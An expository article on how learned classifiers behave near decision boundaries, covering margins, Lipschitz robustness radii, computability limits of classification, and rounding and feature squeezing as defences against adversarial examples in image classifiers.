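# How learned classifiers behave near their decision boundaries when inputs are noisy or rounded

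## What is a decision boundary, and when does an inexact input cross it?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a finite list of classes. For example, it might assign a photograph to an animal, or a set of sensor readings to "fault" or "no fault". A learned classifier gets its internal numbers, called weights, by fitting to examples rather than from hand-written rules. Most learned classifiers, including neural networks, compute a real number for each class, called the *score* (or "logit" in much of the literature), and then return the class with the largest score. Because the inputs vary more or less continuously but the list of classes is finite, there are places among the inputs where an arbitrarily small change alters the answer. This matters in practice because sensors add noise, converters round values, and people sometimes tamper with inputs on purpose.

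### Scores, margin and distance

A feedforward network computes its scores by passing the input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a vector z, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, adds a vector b of constants (the biases), and applies an activation function φ to every entry of the result, so its output is φ(Wz + b). A common activation function is ReLU, which returns the larger of its argument and zero. The last layer usually has no activation function, and its outputs are the scores.

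All of these operations are continuous, including ReLU, which has a corner at zero but no jump. A chain of continuous functions is also continuous, so the scores change only a little when the input changes a little. The answer can still jump, because the classifier picks the class with the largest score. Suppose the scores for "cat" and "dog" are 2.001 and 2.000, and a slight change to the picture swaps them. Each score changes by only a thousandth, but the answer changes from cat to dog. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) state the general result in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with controlled sensitivity. They note that any classifier that gives at least two different answers is discontinuous, however well behaved its scores are.

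The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the two largest scores are equal. The *margin* at an input is the largest score minus the second largest, so it is zero on the boundary and positive everywhere else. The *distance to the boundary* is a length in input space, the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the class. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) defines it as the smallest displacement that produces a tie between scores, which is equivalent except for how ties are broken. Several papers use "margin" to mean this distance, including *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), which calls the gap between scores the "logit margin".

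Measuring a distance requires a *norm*, a rule for measuring the size of a change. Most work uses one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. For an image, a limit on the ℓ2 norm caps the total change over all pixels, whereas a limit on the ℓ∞ norm caps each pixel's change separately, so every pixel can change by the full amount at once. Neither is obviously the right measure of a "small change", and *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) describes choosing an adequate metric as an open problem.

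The *perturbation ball* of radius ε around an input is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it in the chosen norm. It is a round ball in ℓ2 and a cube in ℓ∞. An input is *robust at ε* when every input in its perturbation ball gets the same class. It is therefore robust at every ε below its distance to the boundary and at no ε above it. A robust classification can still be incorrect because, as Brau and colleagues point out, a model that is confidently wrong at an input may stay wrong throughout the perturbation ball.

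### Where the error comes from

Random measurement noise is the most familiar source of inexact inputs. Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues (2026), in *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind*, write a camera's recorded image as the clean signal plus a sum of noise terms. Shot noise comes from counting photons, which follows a Poisson distribution. Read noise comes from the electronics and is approximately Gaussian with mean zero. Banding noise shifts a whole row of pixels together. In low light the camera may also have a wrong value for black, which offsets every pixel by the same amount. Measurement error can therefore be correlated across pixels and have a nonzero average. Gaussian noise is also unbounded, so no finite ε is certain to cover it, and one can only give the probability that the error stays inside a given ball.

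Unlike noise or rounding, an adversary's perturbation has a direction chosen by a person who may know the classifier. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses "evasion attack" to mean modifying a deployed model's inputs so that they stay similar to the originals but change its predictions. Here ε is an assumption about how much the adversary can alter the input, rather than a property of an instrument. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that changes too slight for a viewer to notice could make image classifiers fail on pictures they had previously got right. On AlexNet, a leading network of the time, the average distortion over 64 pictures was about 0.0065 on pixel values between 0 and 1. They named the altered pictures *adversarial examples*, and Brau and colleagues credit Biggio and co-workers with showing the same weakness independently.

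Rounding to a grid is the third source, and the easiest to bound. An image with 8-bit pixels stores each intensity as k/255 for a whole number k from 0 to 255. Rounding to the nearest such value moves a pixel by at most half a step, 1/510 or about 0.002, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/510 contains every possible rounding error. Over the 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image, the ℓ2 norm of the error can reach 28/510, or about 0.055. Rounding is a fixed function, so the same input always gives the same error, but Mohammadi and colleagues model the error as a random number spread evenly over one step, which is convenient for simulating a camera.

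A fourth error arises during the computation. Computers store real numbers to a limited number of significant digits and round after each operation (*floating-point arithmetic*), so the computed scores differ slightly from their exact values. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that this rounding can make a network's outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are. The continuity argument above therefore holds for a network computed in exact arithmetic, but only approximately for one run on a computer. Because this error affects the scores, the relevant comparison is with the margin. If every computed score lies within δ of its exact value, the computer picks the same class as the exact scores would whenever the exact margin exceeds 2δ.

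Robustness at ε applies to errors in the input itself, whatever their source. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) note in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that their guarantees cover noise and sensor failure as well as attacks, provided the error stays within the stated size.

### The linear case, worked through

For a linear classifier, we can calculate the distance to the boundary exactly. Suppose there are two classes, A and B. The score of A is w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and w·x is the sum of each weight times its coordinate, and the score of B is fixed at zero. The margin is then |w·x + b|, and the boundary is the line (in higher dimensions, the flat surface) where w·x + b = 0.

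A change δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. Among all changes of ℓ2 length ε, the most effective one points straight along w or straight against it, and it shifts the score by ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the ℓ2 norm of the weights. The score reaches zero when ε‖w‖₂ equals |w·x + b|, so

ℓ2 distance to the boundary = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

No change with a smaller ℓ2 norm can alter the answer, which is why *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes a two-class linear classifier as already certifiable. Under ℓ∞, each coordinate may move by up to ε, and the worst case moves every one of them in the direction that hurts, according to the sign of its weight. The total shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, so

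ℓ∞ distance to the boundary = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses both formulas. Its algorithm searches for small perturbations that change the predicted class, treating the network as linear at each step.

For example, let w = (3, 4) and b = −5, and take the input (2, 1). The score of A is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, so the classifier returns A with margin 5. The ℓ2 norm of w is 5, so the boundary is at ℓ2 distance 1, and the nearest point on it is (1.4, 0.2). The ℓ1 norm of w is 7, so the ℓ∞ distance is 5/7, about 0.714. Lowering both coordinates by that much makes the scores tie.

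An error shorter than the distance to the boundary cannot change the class, but a longer one does not always change it. The error (−0.7, −0.8), barely longer than 1, lowers the score by 5.3 and flips the class. The error (−4, 3) is five units long but runs parallel to the boundary, so the score stays at exactly 5. An error δ flips a linear classifier's decision when w·δ has the opposite sign to the score and a larger magnitude. In this example both weights are positive, so an offset common to all coordinates, like the camera's wrong black level, lies in the worst direction for an error of a given ℓ∞ size.

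The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances to the boundary are similar in two dimensions but can differ greatly when there are many inputs. If a linear score has d weights of equal size, ‖w‖₁ is √d times ‖w‖₂, so for 784 pixels the ℓ∞ distance is 1/28 of the ℓ2 distance. A radius is therefore very hard to interpret unless its norm is given.

Multiplying all the scores by ten raises the score of A at (2, 1) to 50 and leaves that of B at zero, so the margin grows tenfold. But w is now (30, 40), with ℓ2 norm 50, so the distance is 50/50 = 1, as before. The classifier still assigns every input to the same class, and its boundary has not moved. A large margin alone is therefore not evidence that an input is safe.

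With more than two classes, the leading class c has a boundary with each rival j. Hein and Andriushchenko find the distance to the nearest boundary by dividing each rival's score gap by the norm of w_c − w_j and taking the smallest result. The nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. Suppose class A has a constant score of 0, B has the score x₁ − 2, and C has the score 3x₂ − 3. At the origin the scores are 0, −2 and −3, so B is second and C is last. But B's boundary with A is two units away and C's is only one, because C's score rises three times as fast.

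*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) observes that linear classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which people often see as a flaw of deep networks in particular. When Szegedy and colleagues tested classifiers on handwritten digits, the average distortion that brought accuracy on the training set to zero was similar for one of their linear classifiers (0.062) and a network with two hidden layers (0.058).

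### From margin to distance

For a deep network, no formula like those above is known for the distance to the decision boundary, and computing that distance exactly is intractable in general. Computing the margin takes only one run of the network, which raises the question of how well it can substitute for the distance.

A classifier's margin can sometimes rank inputs well by their distance to the decision boundary. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested this on image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. They estimated each test image's ℓ∞ distance with an attack that looks for the closest boundary point, then compared the ranking by distance with the ranking by margin. The two agreed well for most of the models, with correlations of up to 0.86. For two models the agreement was weaker, and the margin was a poor detector of fragile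 inputs. The estimated distances are upper bounds, since an attack can miss the nearest crossing. A ranking also doesn't give the radius within which an input can change without crossing the boundary.

To get a radius one has to know how fast the margin can shrink. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input, with each change measured in a stated norm. Let c be the winning class at x, let j be any other class, and let g be the score of c minus the score of j. Suppose g changes by at most L per unit of input. Then for any x′ within ε of x,

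g(x′) ≥ g(x) − Lε.

If m is the margin at x, then g(x) is at least m for every rival j, so g(x′) is at least m − Lε. This is positive when ε is below m/L, so c still has the highest score at x′. **An input with margin m is therefore robust at every ε below m/L**, provided that L holds for each pair of classes. In the linear case, L is the norm of w and m/L is the distance to the boundary. Scaling up the scores to increase the margin doesn't change m/L, because multiplying the scores by ten multiplies both m and L by ten.

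The safe radius depends on which function L belongs to. Brau and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant for the whole vector of scores, which gives a radius of m/(√2·L) under ℓ2. The factor of √2 is needed because, when one score falls by a and another rises by a, the vector moves by √2·a but the gap between the two scores closes by 2a.

For nonlinear classifiers, m/L is only a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, and it can be far smaller than the true distance. Suppose the input is a single number x, and the score difference between two classes is −1 up to x = −0.1, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.1, and stays at 1 after that. At x = 1 the margin is 1 and the boundary, at zero, is 1 unit away. But the steepest slope is 10, so m/L is 0.1. Hein and Andriushchenko criticized the use of a single global constant for this reason, since an ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat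 over large regions with sharp transitions between them, and the transitions alone would determine L. They instead bound the slope only inside a ball of radius R around the input, take the smaller of R and m/L as the safe radius, and choose the R that makes that radius largest. In the example, the score difference is constant inside a ball of radius 0.9, so the guarantee rises from 0.1 to 0.9. In their experiments, the local bounds on L were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

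Underestimating L is worse than overestimating it. An overestimate makes the guaranteed radius m/L smaller than necessary, but an underestimate makes it too large, so it may include a differently classified input. Zhou and colleagues therefore ask for a tight upper bound on L, and the networks that Brau and colleagues survey have such a bound by construction. If an input lies on the boundary, m is zero and the inequality yields no radius, whatever the value of L. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (2024) proves that in sufficiently general problems no algorithm decides the class of every input.

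## Can a computer always tell which side of the boundary an input lies on?

A program can find the class of any input off the decision boundary if it can compute the scores and get accurate enough measurements of the input. No program can do this for every input, including those on the boundary, however long it runs. The consequences of this limit depend on the kind of inputs and the kind of guarantee required.

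### Computing with approximations

A computer cannot store most real numbers exactly, because doing so would take infinitely many digits. Computability theory, the study of what programs can calculate in principle, therefore uses a model that goes back to Alan Turing. In this model, a program receives a real number x only as a list of fractions q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, where q_k differs from x by at most 2⁻ᵏ. The program can read as many entries as it needs, and it has unlimited time and memory.

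A function f is *computable* if a single program can turn any such list for any x into a list of the same kind for f(x). For a classifier with classes 1 to C, an output with an error below 1/2 identifies the class. So a program computes a classifier if it always prints the correct class after reading finitely many entries.

This model assumes more accurate input than a real sensor can provide. A sensor has a fixed error, so its user can't keep requesting readings that are each twice as accurate as the last. Any task that is impossible in the model is therefore also impossible with a sensor.

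The simplest classifier with a boundary takes a single number x and returns "positive" or "negative". A program can test the sign of x by reading approximations q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, where q_k is within 2⁻ᵏ of x. It stops at the first q_k whose absolute value exceeds 2⁻ᵏ and returns the sign of q_k, which must also be the sign of x.

Suppose x = 2⁻²⁰, which is about one millionth. The 22nd entry is at least 2⁻²⁰ − 2⁻²² = 3 × 2⁻²², which exceeds 2⁻²², so the program stops there at the latest. It may stop sooner if an earlier entry is too high. But the 21st entry may not be enough, because it could be as low as 2⁻²¹, which equals the threshold without exceeding it. Halving x makes the latest possible stopping point one entry later.

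If x = 0, every q_k has an absolute value of at most 2⁻ᵏ, so the program never stops. It can't conclude that x is zero either, because some tiny nonzero number would fit all the entries it has read so far.

No program can return the correct sign for every input. Suppose a program always returns a sign and is given the list 0, 0, 0, …, which is valid for x = 0. It must return a sign after reading some finite number n of entries. If it returns "positive", it is wrong about −2⁻ⁿ, because a valid list for that number can start with the same n zeros. If it returns "negative", it is wrong about 2⁻ⁿ for the same reason. This holds whichever class zero belongs to.

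### Why no program classifies every input

The same argument works in any number of dimensions, with any number of classes. The first step is to show that a computable classifier must be continuous. Suppose a program computes a classifier f on some domain D, and take any input x in D. Give the program a list for x in which each q_k is within half of 2⁻ᵏ of x, and suppose it prints a class c after reading n entries. Take another input x′ in D that is within half of 2⁻ⁿ of x. For every k up to n, the distance from x′ to q_k is at most half of 2⁻ⁿ plus half of 2⁻ᵏ, which is no more than 2⁻ᵏ. The entries that the program read could therefore also begin a list for x′, so it must print c for x′ too. Every input in D thus has a ball around it in which all inputs from D get the same class, which is what continuity means for a function with finitely many values.

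Next, suppose the domain is a box, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and that f gives different classes to two inputs a and b. Move along the straight line from a to b, and let z be the point where the class of a first ends. By continuity, z has the same class as all nearby points on the line. The points just before z have the class of a, so z and the points just after it do too, which contradicts the choice of z. If z were b itself, b would have the class of a, which is also a contradiction. So f gives every input in the box the same class. The same holds for any *connected* domain, meaning one that does not split into two separate open pieces. Zhou and colleagues prove the result for boxes in terms of open sets.

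Combining these two steps, a classifier on a connected domain is computable only if it gives every input the same class.

*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* points out that a network's scores are computable if its weights and activation function are. The difficulty comes from the discontinuous step that turns scores into a class. A program can calculate the margin to any desired accuracy, but it can't always determine whether the margin is exactly zero.

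For inputs off the boundary, a version of the sign test works. Suppose L is a Lipschitz constant for the gap between any two scores, and the program can calculate the scores at each q_k exactly, as it can for a ReLU network whose weights are fractions. The program stops when the margin at q_k exceeds L × 2⁻ᵏ, because x must then have the same class as q_k. If the margin at x is m, the program is certain to stop once 2⁻ᵏ is below m/(2L), which is half the radius within which x is sure to keep its class. The accuracy needed therefore depends on how close the input is to the boundary, and no level of accuracy is enough for an input on the boundary.

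The result also holds under the other standard definitions of "computable". Even under the weakest one in common use, Banach–Mazur computability, computable functions are continuous. Theorists have described machines that could overcome some of the limits by processing real numbers with infinite precision. But *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* notes that no commercial computer is more powerful in this sense than a Turing machine, the standard model of a digital computer.

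### Inputs that a program could generate

The proof above covers all real inputs. The main definition in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (preprint 2024; *Journal of Fourier Analysis and Applications*, 2025) requires a program to succeed only on computable inputs. A real number is computable if some program can approximate it to any desired accuracy. √2 and π are computable, but most real numbers are not, because there are only as many programs as whole numbers. Handling only computable inputs is an easier task, so showing that it is still impossible takes a separate proof.

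The computable points of a box do not form a connected set, although the paper treats them as one. If t is a number that is not computable, every computable number lies either below t or above it, so the computable numbers split into two separate open pieces. A function that is 1 below t and 2 above it is continuous at every computable number but is not constant.

The theorem is still true, and bisection proves it. The argument for continuity still holds, because lists for two nearby computable inputs can begin with the same entries. So if a classifier takes two values on the computable points of a box, it also takes two values at points a and b whose coordinates are fractions. The midpoint of a and b differs in class from at least one of them, so we can run the program on the midpoint and keep a half of the segment whose endpoints have different classes. Repeating this step produces endpoints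 that close in on a point z, which is computable because a program generated them. The program must print a class for z, and by continuity it prints the same class for every computable input near z. But the endpoints get arbitrarily close to z and always have different classes, so no such program exists.

This also settles the function that jumps at t. If it were computable, bisection would generate approximations to t, which is impossible.

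### Confirming one class at a time

Even when no program can classify every input, a program may still be able to confirm that an input belongs to a particular class. A class is *semi-decidable* if some program confirms every member in finite time, though it may run forever on inputs that are not members. Proposition 3.3 of *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* states that a classifier is computable exactly when all its classes are semi-decidable. If a classifier is computable, the program that computes it can also confirm membership of each class. If all the classes are semi-decidable, a program can run their confirming programs side by side. Every input belongs to one class, so one of them eventually confirms the input's class.

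A program that confirms an input after reading n entries also confirms all sufficiently close inputs, so a semi-decidable class can't include any point on its own edge. If a classifier puts zero in the "positive" class, a program can confirm every negative number, but no program can confirm zero as positive without also confirming nearby negative numbers. Putting zero in the negative class instead would create the same problem for that class.

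The paper gives an example of a computable classifier. Its domain consists of two intervals, (0, 1) for class 1 and (2, 3) for class 2, and the program checks whether the input is above or below 1.5. In the list model, the program needs only q₁ to do this. Because q₁ differs from the input by at most 1/2, it is below 1.5 for every input in class 1 and above 1.5 for every input in class 2.

But this works only if no input falls between 1 and 2. Many applications need to recognise inputs that belong to none of the known classes, such as a corrupted image or an unfamiliar object. If we add a third class for the numbers from 1 to 2, the domain becomes the whole interval (0, 3), which is connected, and the classifier is no longer computable. A neural network usually returns a class for every point in a box, so its domain has no gaps.

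### Must the classes be a positive distance apart?

Proposition 3.5 of the same paper makes the more sweeping claim that a classifier is never computable if two of its classes are at distance zero, meaning that some members of the two classes are arbitrarily close together. The proposition appears in essentially the same words in the 2024 preprint and the journal version. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024), in *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, restate it as a requirement that the classes be "strictly separated". They add that this separation is usually missing in practice, since most tasks come from a continuous process, and conclude that common classification problems don't allow performance guarantees.

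The proposition is false as printed. The sign function on the nonzero real numbers is a counterexample. The positive and negative numbers are at distance zero from each other, but the sign test stops on every input and classifies it correctly. The example also fits Proposition 3.3, because both classes are semi-decidable.

The proposition depends on whether the domain contains a point where the classes meet. A correct version is that **a classifier is not computable if some computable input in its domain is the limit of computable inputs from another class**. A computable classifier would have to assign a single class to all inputs in some small ball around that input, but every such ball contains computable inputs from another class. The original wording is also correct if the domain is closed and bounded and all real inputs count, not only computable ones. Pairs of inputs from the two classes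 that get closer and closer together must then accumulate at some point in the domain, where the classifier is discontinuous.

A positive distance between classes doesn't guarantee computability either. If we number all computer programs, we can define a classifier that puts each whole number in class 1 if its program eventually halts and in class 2 if it runs forever. Members of different classes are always at least 1 apart, but no program can compute this classifier, because doing so would solve Turing's halting problem.

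Distance zero does rule out answering at a fixed level of accuracy. Suppose a program must answer after n entries, whatever the input. If two classes are at distance zero, some input from one lies within 2⁻ⁿ of some input from the other. A fraction close to their midpoint is then a valid entry for both inputs at every position up to n, so the program can't tell them apart and is wrong about one. The sign test on nonzero numbers eventually gives an answer for every input, but no fixed number of entries is enough for all inputs. Sensors have fixed accuracy, so this weaker result is closer to the practical situation than the proposition is.

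### Can a program report its own mistakes?

A program that can't be right on every input might still be useful if it could signal when its output is wrong. This signal is called an *exit flag*. Let f be the classification we want, and let f̂ be a computable function that approximates it. For a tolerance τ, f̂ is successful at x if f̂(x) is within τ of f(x). A perfect exit flag returns 1 wherever f̂ is successful and 0 everywhere else.

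Proposition 4.1 of *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* states that a perfect flag is computable exactly when the set of successes is *decidable*, meaning that some program determines in finite time whether any given input belongs to the set. A one-sided flag, which confirms every success but may run forever on a failure, exists exactly when the set of successes is semi-decidable. Both statements follow almost directly from the definitions.

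By Corollary 4.3, an approximation f̂ with a decidable set of successes exists on a connected domain if and only if some computable function is within τ of f everywhere. A perfect flag is itself a classifier with two classes, so by the theorem above, it is computable only if it returns the same answer for every input. If that answer is always 1, then f̂ is successful everywhere.

However, the flag could also return 0 everywhere, and the corollary does not cover this case. Suppose f is the sign function, with values 1 and −1, and f̂ always returns 10. With a tolerance of 1/2, f̂ fails on every input, so a flag that returns 0 everywhere correctly reports failure. But no computable function is within 1/2 of the sign function everywhere. The corollary therefore needs the extra condition that f̂ is successful for at least one input.

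When the classes are whole numbers, rounding an approximation with error below 1/2 gives the right class. If a program could compute such an approximation for every input, the classifier would be computable, which is impossible for a non-constant classifier on a connected domain. So if a program for such a classifier gets even one input right, it can't have an exit flag that always correctly indicates whether its output is right.

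An example in the paper shows that one-sided flags can do better. It approximates the sign function by f̂(x) = (2/π) arctan(x), which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, the approximation is successful when x is more than about 6.31 from zero. A program can confirm any such success by applying the sign test to |x| minus the exact threshold. Replacing x with 1000x in the formula lowers the threshold to about 0.0063. But the threshold can't reach zero, because a function that stayed within 0.1 of the sign function on both sides of zero would have to jump there, and computable functions can't jump.

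The example works only if the sign of zero is 1 or −1. Under the common convention that it is 0, the approximation is exactly right at zero but wrong at all other nearby inputs. No program can then confirm that it is right at zero.

With the sign of zero set to 1 or −1, a program can also confirm failure for every input strictly inside the thresholds. It runs forever only when the input is exactly on one of the two thresholds, so the flag has replaced one undecidable input, zero, with two.

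The 2024 preprint of *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* applied these results to a question from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel about whether autonomous systems can recognise when they need human help. It concluded that digital hardware can't run the algorithms Kahneman and Abbeel had in mind, and that no algorithm recognises every failure on a non-computable problem. The second claim is too strong unless the algorithm must also halt on every success. Suppose f is the sign function, with zero counted as positive, and f̂ always returns 1. Then f̂ fails exactly on the negative numbers, and the sign test confirms every one of these failures.

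The journal version makes more cautious claims. It presents the results as evidence of a limit on autonomous systems, giving the example that nobody can guarantee a self-driving car will ask for help whenever computability limits its performance. It also acknowledges that the effect on practical performance is unclear, and suggests that we will have to rely on weaker measures of reliability, such as statistical testing. The theorems only rule out a flag that is exactly right about every success and every failure, so they still allow one that sometimes gives an unnecessary warning.

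Crook, Morgan, Pauly and Roggenbach (2023) reached a more positive conclusion in *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning*. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* attributes the difference to their assumption that the classification problem is computable. They ask whether one can build a formal verification system for such a problem, whereas the negative results concern problems that are not computable. The two sets of results are compatible because some problems are computable, such as the separated intervals and the sign function without zero.

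### How much do boundary inputs matter?

One objection is that inputs exactly on the boundary are too rare to matter. Zhou and colleagues note that decision boundaries typically have measure zero, meaning they have no volume, just as a line in a plane has no area. If inputs come from a distribution with a smooth density, the probability that an input lands exactly on such a boundary is zero, so the sign test stops with probability 1.

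*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* gives two reasons for not measuring the size of the set of failures instead. There is no established theory of algorithms for this purpose. More importantly, the authors want a guarantee for the input at hand, and knowing that this set is small reveals little about any particular input.

An appendix to the paper describes one way to make the alternative precise, called recursive approximability. For any n, the program must always halt, and it may be wrong only on a set of measure below 2⁻ⁿ. The sign function on the interval from −1 to 1 meets this standard. The program reads only entry n + 2 and returns its sign. It can be wrong only if x is within 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾ of zero, and these inputs form an interval of length 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. The program doesn't indicate which of its answers are wrong, whereas a semi-decision program is never wrong but may never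 answer.

The objection is convincing if the program can keep getting better approximations and nobody chooses the inputs to cause trouble. It is much weaker when the input has a fixed error ε, because the class is then in doubt for every input within ε of the boundary, and together these inputs have nonzero volume.

In many dimensions, inputs close enough to the boundary for a rounding error to change their class can make up a large share of the domain. For example, suppose a linear classifier checks whether the average pixel of a 28 × 28 image is above 1/2, and each pixel is an independent random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ distance from an image to the boundary is the gap between its average and 1/2. The average has a standard deviation of about 0.0103, so for about 15% of these images the gap is below 1/510, the largest error that rounding to 8 bits can cause in a pixel.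 Some error of that size would change the class of each of those images, even though the probability that an image lies exactly on the boundary is zero. Photographs are not random pixels, so the share for a real classifier could be very different.

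## Does rounding the input to a finite grid remove the problem?

Rounding the input to a finite grid makes classification computable, because some program classifies all of the finitely many grid values correctly. The answer can still be unstable, since neighbouring grid values can belong to different classes and a small change in the input can change which value it rounds to.

### Every classifier on a bounded grid is computable

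A program can read an 8-bit image exactly, as a list of whole numbers, so it never needs a better approximation. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* states that every classifier on a bounded grid is computable (Proposition 4.11 in the journal version, 4.12 in the preprint). The grid has finitely many points, so a program can store each point's class in a table and look up the input.

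Nobody could build this table for real images. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, one per colour channel in each pixel, so there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images, or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. We also can't prove a single image robust by trying all its immediate neighbours. If each value can stay the same, rise by one step or fall by one step, there are 3³⁰⁷² combinations, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶.

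The proposition also doesn't provide a way to find the correct entries. For example, the classifier that sorts numbered programs by whether they eventually halt is computable on the bounded grid of the first million programs, because a correct table with a million entries exists. But no single method can fill in the tables for every size, because the classifier is not computable on the unbounded grid of all whole numbers. The paper notes that unbounded grids rarely arise in practice. It also suggests, without a formal proof, that non-computable classifiers are less of a problem on whole numbers than on real numbers. A program can easily sort whole numbers into odd and even, but every non-constant classifier on the real line is non-computable.

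A trained network is a practical replacement for the table. For a ReLU network whose weights are fractions, a program can compare the exact scores at any grid point and break ties by a fixed rule. This requires exact arithmetic, which networks rarely use.

### When does the rounded answer match the original one?

Light intensities and temperatures vary continuously, so the classification we want may be a function f of real numbers. Rounding the input replaces f(x) with f(round(x)). According to a second proposition in the same paper (4.12 in the journal version, 4.13 in the preprint), if f is not computable, no program can decide for every x whether these two values agree to within a small enough tolerance.

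The paper presents this as a direct consequence of its results on exit flags, but the function f that rounds to the nearest whole number is an exception. It jumps at the midpoints between whole numbers, so it is not computable. But rounding its input first doesn't change its output, so a program that always reports agreement is always right.

The proposition is correct if f(x) and f(round(x)) differ at some computable input p, and the tolerance is no larger than that difference. Rounding leaves whole numbers unchanged, so the two values agree there. A flag for agreement would therefore return 1 at zero and 0 at p, but no program can compute a non-constant classifier on the real line. This argument holds even if f is computable, so the difficulty comes from the rounding.

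Suppose the correct class is "positive" when x is above 0.3, and we round x to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded down. Inputs above 0.5 round to 1 or more, so they still count as positive, but inputs above 0.3 and up to 0.5 round to 0 and get the wrong class. A program that can read increasingly accurate approximations of x can determine whether rounding changes the class of x, unless x is exactly 0.3 or 0.5.

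A program that receives only the rounded value gets zero for both 0.2 and 0.4, so it can't detect that its answer is right for the first and wrong for the second. The same happens in any grid cell that the original boundary cuts in two, and no later processing can recover the difference.

### Rounding has jumps of its own

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the 8-bit levels 127/255 and 128/255 lie on either side of 0.5. Two inputs 10⁻⁹ apart, one just below 0.5 and one just above, round to levels 1/255 apart, which multiplies their difference by about four million. Rounding therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, and no program can compute the rounded value of every real input.

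Rounding moves the decision boundary to the edges of grid cells, but the whole process from real-valued input to class is still discontinuous and not computable unless every input gets the same class. Suppose a classifier returns class A when a single pixel value exceeds 0.3012. The nearest levels on either side of this threshold are 76/255 (about 0.2980) and 77/255 (about 0.3020), so with rounding the answer changes halfway between them, at 76.5/255, or 0.3. In any number of dimensions, every point on the new boundary is within half a step of the old boundary in ℓ∞, because rounding moves each coordinate by at most half a step.

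### How large is the rounding error?

Rounding to 8 bits changes each value by at most half a step, or about 0.002. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the ℓ2 norm of the error is largest when all 3,072 values are off by that much, which gives √3072/510, or about 0.109.

The typical error is smaller. If the errors are independent and spread evenly over one step, the average squared error is the step squared divided by 12. The ℓ2 norm of the error is then about √(3072/12)/255 = 16/255, or 0.063. Because the norm combines 3072 values, it lies between 0.061 and 0.065 for nearly all images.

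CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photographs, has images of this size. Researchers commonly certify classifiers on it at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.141. This radius is larger than the largest possible rounding error, so a certificate at the rounded image guarantees that the unrounded image would get the same class. It also leaves room for other errors with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.032 when the rounding error is at its largest, and about 0.078 when it is typical.

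Deliberate attacks usually change the input more than rounding does. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, ran eleven attacks on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool made the smallest ℓ2 changes, at 0.235, almost four times the typical rounding error. But 8-bit rounding is too fine to stop attacks. On ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, one attack changed the class of all 100 test images with an ℓ∞ distortion of 0.004, about one step of the grid.

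### Coarser rounding as a defence

A coarser grid might round these changes away. To reduce an image to i bits per value, Xu and colleagues multiply each value by 2ⁱ − 1, round it to a whole number, and divide the result by 2ⁱ − 1. They call this and similar simplifications "feature squeezing". At 4 bits there are 16 levels, 1/15 apart.

Reducing CIFAR-10 images to 4 bits raised accuracy across the eleven attacks from 2.27% to 44.82%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 94.84% to 93.11%. Reducing images of handwritten digits to pure black and white raised accuracy under attack from 13.00% to 62.70%.

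The attackers in these tests did not know about the rounding. Xu and colleagues advised against using it as the only defence, because an attacker could set every pixel to either 0.49 or 0.51. The image would look plain grey, but rounding to black and white could turn it into any picture the attacker wanted. They proposed classifying each image with and without squeezing, and flagging it if the two predictions differ too much. By combining several kinds of squeezing, they detected 85% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, again from attackers unaware of the defence, and falsely flagged about 5% of normal images. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that an attacker who knows about the detector must fool the classifier while keeping the two predictions close.

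Rounding guarantees a stable answer when every value in the image is more than ε from the edge of its cell, because no change within ε then affects the rounded image. When pixels are rounded to black or white, the only edge is at 0.5, so a digit image whose pixels are all below 0.2 or above 0.8 is robust at every ℓ∞ radius up to 0.3. The guarantee almost never applies to ordinary photographs rounded to 4 bits. For ε = 0.031, a common ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10, only about 7% of evenly spread values are far enough from an edge, so there is practically no chance that all 3,072 values in an image will be.

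Rounding also enlarges the changes that it doesn't remove. If we add 0.031 to values spread evenly across 4-bit cells, about 47% of them cross an edge, and their rounded values jump by 1/15. The rest round to the same value as before. The average change after rounding is still 0.031.

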